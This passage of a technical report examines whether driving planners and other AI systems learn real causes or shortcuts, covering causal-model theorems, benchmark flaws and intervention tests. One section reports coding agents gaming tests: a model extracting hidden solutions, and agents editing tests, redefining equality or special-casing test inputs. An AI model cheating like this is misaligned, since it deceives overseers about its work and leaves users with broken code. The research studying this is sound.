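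Even perfect experiments that intervene on a system may not establish a counterfactual, which is what the system would have done in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a car might brake in half of all trials with a pedestrian and half of all trials without one. It could be ignoring pedestrians and braking at random, or it could have a hidden setting that makes it brake only for pedestrians in half the trials and only for empty crossings in the other half. Both explanations fit the results, but if the car has just braked for a pedestrian, it would also have braked without her under the first explanation and not under the second. Unlike doctors, who can't treat the same patient twice, engineers can rerun the software on the same recording with the same random numbers and only the pedestrian removed. This shows whether the car would still have braked, but not how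 the people around it would have reacted.

### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

If interventions separate good rules from shortcuts, then perhaps a system that does well under enough of them must have the causes right. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem to this effect. By a causal model they mean a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, along with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. A utility function scores each decision in each situation, and the agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Their main assumptions are these:

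- The decision does not alter the conditions that determine its utility. Labelling an X-ray satisfies this, but steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the utility function and the list of variables, which includes all common causes.
- The agent's regret is at most *δ* under every mixture of local interventions, when it knows which mixture applies. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture applies several interventions with set probabilities.

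Under these conditions, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The error in each of the model's probabilities is zero when *δ* is zero and grows in proportion to *δ* while *δ* is small. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned ones where a change in some variable happens to leave the expected utility the same.

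The proof is a recipe for reading the model off the agent's choices. Suppose that braking is worth 9 points more than driving on if a pedestrian is in the road, and 1 point less if the road is clear. A researcher wants to know *p*, the probability of a pedestrian when someone forces the brake lights ahead to come on. She covers the car's cameras (which the theorem counts among the shifts an agent must handle) and gives it a mixture. With probability *q* someone has forced the lights on, and otherwise someone has cleared the road. The expected advantage of braking is

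*q*(9*p* − (1 − *p*)) − (1 − *q*) = 10*pq* − 1.

A car with no regret therefore switches from driving on to braking at *q* = 1/(10*p*). If the researcher sees it switch at *q* = 0.25, she can conclude *p* = 0.4. She then repeats the procedure with the brake lights forced off. If *p* is again 0.4, the lights have no effect on whether a pedestrian is there, so the graph has no arrow from lights to pedestrian. A car that treated brake lights as a cause of pedestrians would switch at the wrong points and lose utility. The full proof repeats this for each variable, starting with the direct causes of the utility and working back.

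Regret makes the estimate of *p* less precise. A car that may lose up to 0.1 points can switch anywhere that 10*pq* is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the researcher's estimate could be anything from about 0.36 to 0.44. Larger regret can make weak causes undetectable.

A sceptic could object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves. An agent that makes the best decision under every possible intervention has in effect answered an endless list of causal questions, so it is unsurprising that the answers contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt reply that the decisions reflect only one quantity, the expected utility, yet determine the relations among all its causes, including ones the agent never observes. That is a good reply, and the theorem does rule out an agent that handles every shift without causal knowledge. But the sceptic is right that the assumption is extremely demanding.

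### Agents with many goals

A later theorem replaces new environments with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals in a fixed environment it observes completely. Its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable. They prove that its choices then determine the probability *P* of each next state, given the current state and action, with an error of at most

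√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 51, the error is at most about 0.11, and with *n* = 501 it falls to about 0.03. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, such as a pedestrian running out from behind a van. If *P* = 0.001 and *n* = 51, the bound is about 0.007, seven times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible.

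The theorem also does not cover most of the shortcuts in this report. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but that it must know this to adapt to new environments. A car that could reach any address in a city might therefore still be wrong about brake lights and pedestrians. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a model of this kind. Research on such theorems continues, for instance in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), on robust decisions under uncertainty.

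### What a finite test leaves open

Failure under a shift is informative regardless of the theory. If an autonomous car drives on when testers remove the vehicle ahead but leave the pedestrian, its decision did not depend on her as it should. Success is harder to interpret because the theorem requires success under every shift. If a scene has only 20 yes-or-no features, and testers can force each one on, force it off or leave it alone, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, before counting mixtures, so no test will cover them all.

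Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle a smaller set of shifts to have learned part of the causal model, though they don't prove how much. Statistics can add a modest guarantee. If testers draw 300 shifts at random, keep them secret from the developers and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the car fails on fewer than 1% of shifts drawn in the same way. But the shifts that would expose a particular shortcut may make up much less than 1% of those the testers thought to include, so they should also test directly for the shortcuts they suspect.

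Passing many such tests doesn't prove that a car has a causal model, or that it will act well in situations nobody tested, because the theorem assumes good behaviour under every shift. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any utility function over the same variables, including a bad one. A model that predicts exactly when pedestrians will step out is as useful for squeezing past them as for stopping. Richens and colleagues add that their own theorem shows only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

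Designers also can't be sure that a system has learned the goal they intended. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of movements. Causal confusion about the reward occurred even with large numbers of comparisons. A driving system trained this way could predict the woman's next step correctly and still choose its path based on a feature that merely correlated with the paths people preferred.

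## Benchmark scores earned by shortcuts

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a fixed scoring method that lets researchers compare different teams' systems. For several years the usual benchmark for end-to-end driving was nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore by cars with cameras and lidar. Researchers ran their planners on it in open loop and measured how far each planned path was from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. In 2023, two teams found that a planner could match the best scores without using any camera or lidar data.

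### Planners without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network that they called an "impractical toy". Its only input was 21 numbers. Twelve gave the car's position and heading at four past moments, six gave its velocity and acceleration, and three encoded a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. It collided slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819.

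They also added the inputs one at a time. With only the past path, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The command reveals something about the path to be predicted, because researchers derive it from the recording. It is "turn left" if the human driver ends up more than two metres to the left within three seconds. The camera-based planners received the command too.

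Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, using the same scoring code for every planner. They left out the past path because a human had driven it and it might reveal the answer. They also added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, because the existing measures barely penalised this.

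| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present speed and direction | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network with ego status and command, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD (another camera-based planner), cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
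| UniAD, cameras without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

Without ego status, both camera-based planners had larger errors than a rule that just keeps going. With ego status, they did about as well as the network without cameras, but crossed the edge of the road less often.

Li and colleagues altered the inputs of the trained VAD to test whether it ignored its cameras, since equal scores alone don't prove that it did. When they replaced every image with a blank one, its object detection score fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the vehicle speed given to the model, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

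The speed result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because any planner needs the car's speed, and a sound one would also plan a shorter path if it received half the true speed. The blank images are stronger evidence, because the plans stayed close to the human's when VAD could no longer detect anything. VAD still benefited from its cameras, since without them its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and its road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%.

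### Why continuing as before scores well

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data was straight driving, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually nearly right. Safety depends on the rare moments when it isn't, but they hardly affect an average score.

Suppose a planner always continues at 10 metres a second, and a human driver starts braking at 3 metres per second squared for a pedestrian. After *t* seconds their positions are 1.5*t*² metres apart. The gap is 13.5 metres after three seconds and averages 5.7 metres over the six half-second steps. If this happens in one scene in a hundred, and the planner's average error is 0.30 metres in the others, failing to brake for any pedestrian raises its overall average by only five centimetres, to 0.35 metres.

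Open-loop testing also corrects the planner at each step by restarting it from the human driver's actual speed and acceleration. Once the human begins to brake, the acceleration reading reflects it. A planner that simply extends that reading into the future will also plan to brake, and it gets credit for a decision the human made.

A planner that improves in turns can still score worse on an average over mostly straight driving. Li and colleagues trained their own simple camera-based planner to also detect the lines and edges of the road. Its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but it did worse on straight roads. Because only about 13% of the test scenes were turns, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

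Any single measure can mislead in this way. UniAD has an optional last step that adjusts the planned path to avoid other vehicles. In tests by Li and colleagues, this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. VAD crossed the road edge least when they set its speed input to zero, because it then planned to stay almost still.

### Closed-loop tests and what they miss

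In a closed-loop test, the planner that continues at 10 metres a second hits the first pedestrian who steps out in front of the car. Errors also build up through the ego status. If the car drifts, its recent path includes the drift, and a planner that extends that path will drift further.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues, whose method for removing misleading correlations appeared in the last section, ran both open-loop and closed-loop tests of planners in 2026. For the closed-loop tests, they used Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark with a driving score and a success rate.

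| Planner | Open-loop error on nuScenes | Driving score on Bench2Drive | Success rate on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 45.35 | 17.44% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| VAD | 0.62 m | 44.35 | 16.91% |
| CausalVAD (their own) | 0.54 m | 49.83 | 19.42% |

MomAD had by far the largest open-loop error but succeeded about as often as UniAD and VAD. (VAD's error is larger here than in Li and colleagues' table because Tang, Zhou and colleagues reimplemented VAD.) Planners built for closed-loop driving do much better. Huang and colleagues' system, for example, had a driving score of 78.08 but still failed about half the time.

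Closed-loop tests can still miss some shortcuts. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records two pictures a second, the right action for the next half second is to stay still in 59 of the 60 pictures. A network trained on these pictures can learn that a stationary car should remain stationary, which is wrong only when the light changes. In a simulator, such a car stops at the first red light and never leaves. A test that counts only collisions would give it an excellent score, so closed-loop tests also have to penalise a car for not reaching its destination.

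Researchers disagree about where reliance on ego status comes from. Li and colleagues emphasise the data and the scoring. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the design of the networks, which mix ego status into the representation of the scene at an early stage and so let the planner "drive by inertia". Their alternative has one branch that plans from the scene without ego status, another that plans with it, and a module that combines the two. Li and colleagues' figures give some support to the idea that design matters. Giving VAD ego status only at the early stage, and not in the planner itself, cut its error from 1.25 to 0.72 metres. But a network learns to use this route only if doing so improves its results on the training data, so both explanations are probably right.

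The remedies so far have reduced this reliance without removing it. When Tang, Zhou and colleagues set the speed input to zero, the error of a small version of VAD rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's rose from 0.54 to 4.80, both roughly ninefold increases. CausalVAD did much better with an unrealistic false speed of 100 metres a second, where its error was 6.01 metres and VAD's was 18.31. Although both Tang papers added NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, their primary evaluation was still open-loop nuScenes, more than two years after Zhai and colleagues' toy model.

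### The DriveMind experiments

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models are less prone to this problem because they describe the scene in words before they plan. Their DriveMind dataset contains about 50,000 samples, covering 61 types of scenario, from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives whose annotations include lanes and traffic lights. To keep common scenarios from dominating, they drew from each type in proportion to the square root of its size, so a type with 100 times as many recordings contributed ten times as many samples. About 27% of the samples show simple driving, such as standing in traffic.

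Each sample has camera images and a text input that gives the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal. The model has to write a chain of reasoning and then produce a path. The target path is the one the human driver went on to take. GPT-4.1 wrote the target reasoning from the annotations, the images and that path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and sent back two.

Song and colleagues then trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with different parts of the data missing. They tested each copy on 14 types of scenario, with 200 examples of each type. The scores below are for a three-second horizon, and higher is better.

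| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text input and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and text input, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Text input only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning, text input without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning, no text input | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |
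| The original model, without driving training | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87% |

A model that could not see the road scored as well as the full one. The top three rows differ too little to rank, though the full model collided slightly less often. The result held for a second model, LLaVA-1.6, whose blind version scored 93.03 in open loop against 92.22 for the full version. Omnidrive is an existing system trained partly on questions about what would happen if the car acted differently. It scored about the same as the full Qwen model when given the text input, but its open-loop score fell to 57.32 without it.

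The blind model also did well in closed-loop tests, which should have exposed it. But the tests were non-reactive, meaning other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The recorded traffic had left room for the human driver, so a car that stays near the human's path will usually have room too. Three seconds also gives errors little time to build up.

The blind model shows that a model can pass nuPlan's tests without images, but not that the full model ignored its images. To test this, Song and colleagues gave the trained full model images from a different, contradictory scene. Its scores barely changed (92.36 in open loop and 92.27 in closed loop), and replacing the decision in its written reasoning made just as little difference. Like the blind model, the full model had evidently learned to plan from the text input.

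Reinforcement learning did not help. Song and colleagues describe this stage as a way to strengthen the link between reasoning and planning, and the full model's open-loop score afterwards was 92.25. This is a weaker test than they suggest, because nothing in the reward favoured a path that depended on the scene. Matching the human's positions and speeds, which the shortcut already did well, earned 90% of the reward, and writing the answer in the right format earned the rest.

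### A probe for false readings

Training several copies of a model is expensive, so Song and colleagues also propose a probe that works on an already trained model. It adds a false sideways component, equal to a small fraction *δ* of the car's speed *v*, to the velocity in the text input and leaves the images unchanged. The probe then measures how far the end of the planned path moves and divides that by *δvT*, the distance the car would move sideways in the planning time *T* if the false reading were true. A result of 0 means the model ignored the false reading, and 1 means the end of the path moved as far as the reading implied.

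For a car travelling at 10 metres a second with *δ* = 0.1, the false drift is 1 metre a second, or 3 metres over three seconds. Song and colleagues ran the probe on the full model, after reinforcement learning, in 300 scenarios. The average result was 1.00 at *δ* = 0.02 and 2.17 at *δ* = 0.1, where the end of the path moved by 5.89 metres on average. They also tested GPT-4o, a much larger model, without any driving training, and it scored 1.35 at *δ* = 0.1.

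The probe rests on the debatable assumption that a model which really uses the scene would detect the conflict and rely on the images. Still images show a car's position and heading but not how fast it is sliding sideways, and a speed sensor is normally more reliable than an estimate from pictures. A planner could therefore reasonably score about 1. A score above 2 is harder to defend, because the path then moves more than twice as far as it should even if the reading were true. But cars rarely slide sideways at a tenth of their speed, so part of the overreaction may be a response to an unfamiliar input.

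A second version of the probe avoids some of these difficulties. It keeps the current state and the images but mirrors the past positions, so a car that had been moving left appears to have been moving right. The planned manoeuvre consistently reversed direction. In every case that Song and colleagues inspected, the model's text still correctly supported the original direction, while its planned path went the other way. Past positions are at best a weak reason to turn left or right, so this result is better evidence of a shortcut than the result of the false-velocity test.

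The fine-tuning experiments covered only models of about this size. Larger models might use their cameras more when trained the same way, but their planning scores alone can't show whether they do, because a blind model gets the same scores.

### Coding agents that pass without solving the task

Software agents take more visible shortcuts. An agent has to write or repair a program, and automatic tests determine whether it has succeeded. The agent can sometimes pass the tests without producing a working program.

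METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Figures in R&D World show that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

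| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding them seems fairer, but it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which determine a long time horizon. The two higher figures also far exceed the length of the longest task in the test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though the result was unflattering to OpenAI.

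METR's task was difficult partly because someone has to decide, for each success, whether the agent earned it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while an altered test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Zhong and colleagues tell the agent to follow the instructions when they conflict with the tests, and not to modify the tests. Any pass is therefore a shortcut, so the ideal score is zero.

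They altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected answer, and a "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For tasks from SWE-bench, which are repairs to real software projects, they dropped any task where the original correct repair or an empty one passed the altered tests.

GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

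The rates depended heavily on the conditions:

- On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 passed 92% under the loosest instructions. It passed 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong.
- Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from using the other methods.
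- Giving agents a way to flag a faulty task and quit cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

A cheating rate therefore describes a model's behavior under particular instructions, not a fixed trait. Rates on impossible tasks also don't measure how often an agent takes shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated somewhat more when they could resubmit after failing (38% against 33%, averaged over the models), so a task that no honest attempt can pass may lead to more cheating than ordinary work does. The models they tested are no longer current, but METR's experience with Sol eight months later shows that newer models still cheat.

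### What makes a score informative

A driving score means little unless one knows what a system without cameras would score on the same test. Such a system is called a blind baseline, meaning one that researchers deliberately train without the information the task is supposed to require. On nuScenes, the blind baseline's error was 0.35 metres, so VAD's error of 0.37 metres was no evidence that VAD used its cameras. On the same recordings, UniAD crossed road edges less often than the blind baseline, which was some evidence that UniAD did use its cameras. Blind baselines also take little computing power to train; Zhai and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics processor.

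A blind baseline tests the benchmark, whereas removing an input from a finished system tests that system. Either result can be misleading without the other. A planner may use its cameras properly even if the benchmark is easy to pass blind, and only blanking or swapping its images will show whether it does. A planner that ignores its cameras on a benchmark where they make no difference may still use them where they matter.

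Neither method would catch the car that responds only to brake lights. That car needs its cameras, so blanking them would ruin its driving, and it would do much better than a blind network on a test full of traffic queues. Both results would wrongly suggest that the car responds to pedestrians. To expose the shortcut, the benchmark has to include scenes where it gives the wrong answer, such as one with a pedestrian and no car ahead. ImpossibleBench consists entirely of such cases for coding agents. Benchmarks should also report the results for these scenes separately, because an average over ordinary driving would hide them, as it hid the turns in nuScenes.

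## Experiments that remove or change the cause of a decision

Testers can edit ordinary recordings to make scenes that may be rare, such as a pedestrian with no car ahead. They remove the object that ought to determine the decision and run the system again. Then they run it on the original recording with a different object removed, one of about the same size that should make no difference, such as a parked car. They repeat both edits on many recordings and count how often each one changes the decision.

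Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

selectivity = P(decision changes | cause removed) − P(decision changes | irrelevant object removed).

The score is 1 for a system that always responds to the cause and never to the irrelevant object, and 0 for a system that responds equally to both. Testers need to measure how often the system responds to the irrelevant object because some networks change their decisions after almost any edit. If testers measured only how often it responds to the cause, such a network would appear to respond to pedestrians.

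Suppose a tester has 100 recordings in which a pedestrian steps out and a car too far ahead to matter has its brake lights on. A self-driving car that responds to pedestrians and one that responds only to brake lights both brake in all 100. Suppose also that an irrelevant edit changes each self-driving car's decision in 6 of the recordings.

| What the tester removes | Changed decisions, car that responds to the pedestrian | Changed decisions, car that responds only to brake lights |
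|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 94 | 6 |
| The distant brake lights | 6 | 94 |
| A parked car | 6 | 6 |

The unedited recordings could not distinguish the two cars. With the edits, selectivity for the pedestrian is 0.88 for one car and 0 for the other. The edits are interventions in Pearl's sense, while a score on recorded traffic reflects only associations. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-Drive* that most tests of driving models still measure outcomes such as safety and path accuracy. Such tests do not show whether the model decided on the right grounds.

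### Deleting road users from a forecast

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo (2022) ran a large experiment of this kind on motion forecasting, the prediction of where vehicles and people will go next. Their models receive a map and a list of every road user's position and speed instead of camera images, so removing a road user is much cleaner than it would be in an image.

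The models had to predict the path of the Waymo car that made each recording. Five people watched each 20-second clip and marked every road user that might have influenced the car, including any they were unsure about. Roelofs and colleagues treated a road user as a cause if at least one of the five marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene counted as causes.

Each model predicted six possible paths, and the researchers measured the average displacement error of the closest one. They reported that deleting all the irrelevant road users changed this error by 25–38%, depending on the model. These percentages describe the average size of the change in a scene, whether the error rose or fell, and not how much worse the forecasts became overall. For one model, MultiPath++, the error in individual scenes went up or down by 0.141 metres on average, which is 37.5% of its original average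 error of 0.376 metres. Its forecast improved in 43% of scenes, and its average error across all scenes rose by about 5%, to 0.395 metres.

The forecasts therefore depended on road users that should not have mattered, though the changes mostly cancelled out when averaged. Whether the models were selective depends on which deletions one compares.

| Road users deleted | Mean change in error, up or down |
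|---|---|
| All causes | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 m |
| Irrelevant road users, as many as there were causes | 0.051 m |

Deleting causes had nearly three times the effect on the models of deleting an equal number of irrelevant road users. The first two rows show little difference, but the second involves a much bigger edit because a typical scene has many more irrelevant road users than causes. The equal-number comparison isn't fully matched either, because the causes were closer to the car (28 metres away on average, against 49 metres for all road users), and deleting nearby road users generally had more effect.

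Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the unwanted sensitivity. The models may have used parked cars to work out where the road was, even though they had a map. In support of this, some forecasts no longer followed the road layout once the cars were removed. Nearly empty scenes may also have been rare in training. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the deletions weakened the link between parked cars and roads while also making empty scenes familiar.

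### Hiding the cause of an accident

Some developers now train driving models to generate "what if" questions before making a decision, hoping this will teach the models about causes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested whether it does, using five small vision-language models (1 to 7 billion parameters) and 8,005 videos from three existing collections of accidents and normal driving.

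Each model had to write whether there was an accident, whether its own car was involved, what happened and why. It then chose to stop, decelerate or keep going. For each model, Oh and Lee trained one copy on this format and another on the same format with a counterfactual question and answer just before the decision. For example, the question might be what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal, and the answer might be that there would have been no collision.

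They then hid one of three things in the frames before a collision: the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background. The table gives the share of decisions that differed from the model's decision on the original video. Selectivity is calculated from the first two columns.

| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
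| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no counterfactual training | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counterfactual training | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.519 | −0.022 |
| InternVL2-2B, no counterfactual training | 0.408 | 0.367 | 0.385 | 0.041 |
| InternVL2-2B, counterfactual training | 0.451 | 0.404 | 0.416 | 0.047 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, no counterfactual training | 0.434 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.038 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B, counterfactual training | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.513 | −0.011 |

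Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision nearly half the time regardless of what Oh and Lee hid, so its selectivity was zero. People who did the same task changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than in the other two conditions. Across the 16 combinations of model and training, selectivity ranged from −0.064 to 0.047. Oh and Lee don't give margins of error for these rates. If each rate came from 500 independent videos, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.03, so even 0.047 could easily be due to chance.

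However, zero selectivity does not by itself prove that a model used a shortcut, because the models were also bad at the task. Before counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in only 21.7% of the test videos where stopping was right. It scored about 45% overall, while a model that always chose to keep going would have scored 50%, since that was the right answer in half the videos. If a model fails to brake for a hazard in the original video, we should not expect its decision to change when the hazard is removed. It would be fairer to measure selectivity only on videos where the original decision was right.

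The experiment needed another control, in which each model runs twice on the same unedited video. If a model picks its words partly at random, some of its decisions will change without any edit. This randomness could explain why all three rates were so high, but not why hiding the cause had no additional effect.

Counterfactual training made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's success rate rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on videos where stopping was correct, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on videos where continuing was correct. In a separate test on normal driving, it braked or stopped unnecessarily in 69% of videos, up from 25% before the training.

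A model could brake more often because it detects more real hazards or because it needs less evidence to brake. Its answers about whether there was an accident help distinguish between these explanations.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reported an accident when there was one | Reported an accident when there was none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual training | 60.9% | 50.6% | 10.3 points |
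| Counterfactual training | 75.6% | 67.4% | 8.2 points |

Counterfactual training made Qwen2.5-VL-3B report accidents more often, whether or not a video contained one, but did not make it better at telling the two kinds of video apart. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reverse this. The rate of unnecessary braking was still 67% after one form of reinforcement learning and 61% after another, compared with 22% and 12% for the versions without counterfactual training.

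Oh and Lee also added text to normal videos to check whether words about danger caused the extra braking. The counterfactually trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B braked unnecessarily in 72% of videos with text about a hazard and in 79% with neutral text. It was evidently sensitive to added text, but not because the text mentioned danger. The parts of the image that the words it generated depended on overlapped with the accident-causing object about as much as before.

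This caution can raise a benchmark score because most of nuScenes is straight driving. Oh and Lee also tested models on nuScenes scenes in which the human driver's path moved at least half a metre sideways. A model without counterfactual training planned a sideways move of at least that size in 18.9% of those scenes, and a model with it did so in 5.6%. Better scores after counterfactual training therefore may not reflect better reasoning.

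A larger Qwen model produced the labels in the main experiment, including the descriptions, the counterfactual questions and the decisions treated as correct. People checked 100 of its annotations and found that 14 had serious errors or described things that weren't there. Poor labels could have caused faults in the trained models that careful labelling would have avoided. It is fair to conclude only that this way of adding counterfactual text did not teach these small models to respond to causes. Oh and Lee are cautious about extending this conclusion to specialised driving models.

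### Questions about scenes that did not happen

Hiding an irrelevant object assumes that someone can say which objects are irrelevant, and this can change within a second. *CausalDriveBench* deals with this by dividing the visible objects in a scene into three kinds:

- An active object is one whose absence over the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction.
- A dormant object has no effect yet, but one realistic move within half a second would give it one.
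- A distractor is visible but has no plausible way to affect the car.

At the crossing, the car ahead is active if it is holding up the car behind, a woman about to step off the kerb is dormant, and a parked car across the street is a distractor. A model that treats the woman as a distractor will still plan the right path while she stays on the kerb. Removing her from the picture would not expose the mistake, but asking what would happen if she stepped out might.

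The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 850 nuScenes scenes, most of them with yes-or-no answers. Some ask whether the car would have done the same if an active object had been different, and others whether removing a distractor would change anything. For 1,000 questions where the answer implies different driving, there is also a reference path that the model should then plan. Its creators tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. These are six of the thirteen:

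| Model | Causal questions answered correctly | Path error, scene as recorded | Path error, scene changed by an intervention question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general-purpose) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |

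The best score was 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four of the ten driving models did worse than guessing, but they didn't necessarily have the causes backwards. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if the scoring software can't find a yes, a no or a letter in it, so a model that no longer answers in the required form will also score badly. Alpamayo-1.5-10B scored 33.7 points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, which has the same underlying language model, and part of that gap may be due to the format of its answers.

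UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths for the recorded scenes but came seventh on the questions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was about −0.1, and the benchmark paper concludes that the two abilities are unrelated. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The individual cases are better evidence. They show that a model can plan accurate paths and still answer causal questions badly, so neither result can substitute for the other.

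The models also had trouble planning for altered scenes. Some kept the path they had planned for the original scene, some swerved wildly, and others planned a short, generic path that brought the car almost to a stop. Only WiseAD did better on the altered scenes, because it adjusted its path by a sensible amount.

These results are weaker evidence about driving than they seem, because the benchmark changes the scene only in words. The cameras still show a green light when the model is told to suppose that it is red. A driving model that plans from its camera images will keep going, which would be correct on a real road. A tester has to change the light in the image to find out whether a red light would stop the model.

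The reference paths are synthetic because nobody can record what a human driver would have done in a scene that never happened. A language model produced 1,177 paths using planning tools, and automatic checks discarded 177 of them for hitting something or leaving the road. A path that passes these checks is safe, but it is only one of many safe responses, so a planner that stops three metres earlier than the reference scores worse even though it drives just as well.

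A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, also drafted the diagrams showing which objects affect others. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid diagrams, most often because the draft had treated an irrelevant object as a cause. The reviewed labels seem accurate, since an independent check of 365 questions found an error rate of 0.82%. Because the nuScenes recordings show city driving, the results may not hold for motorways or suburbs.

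### What can mislead the tester

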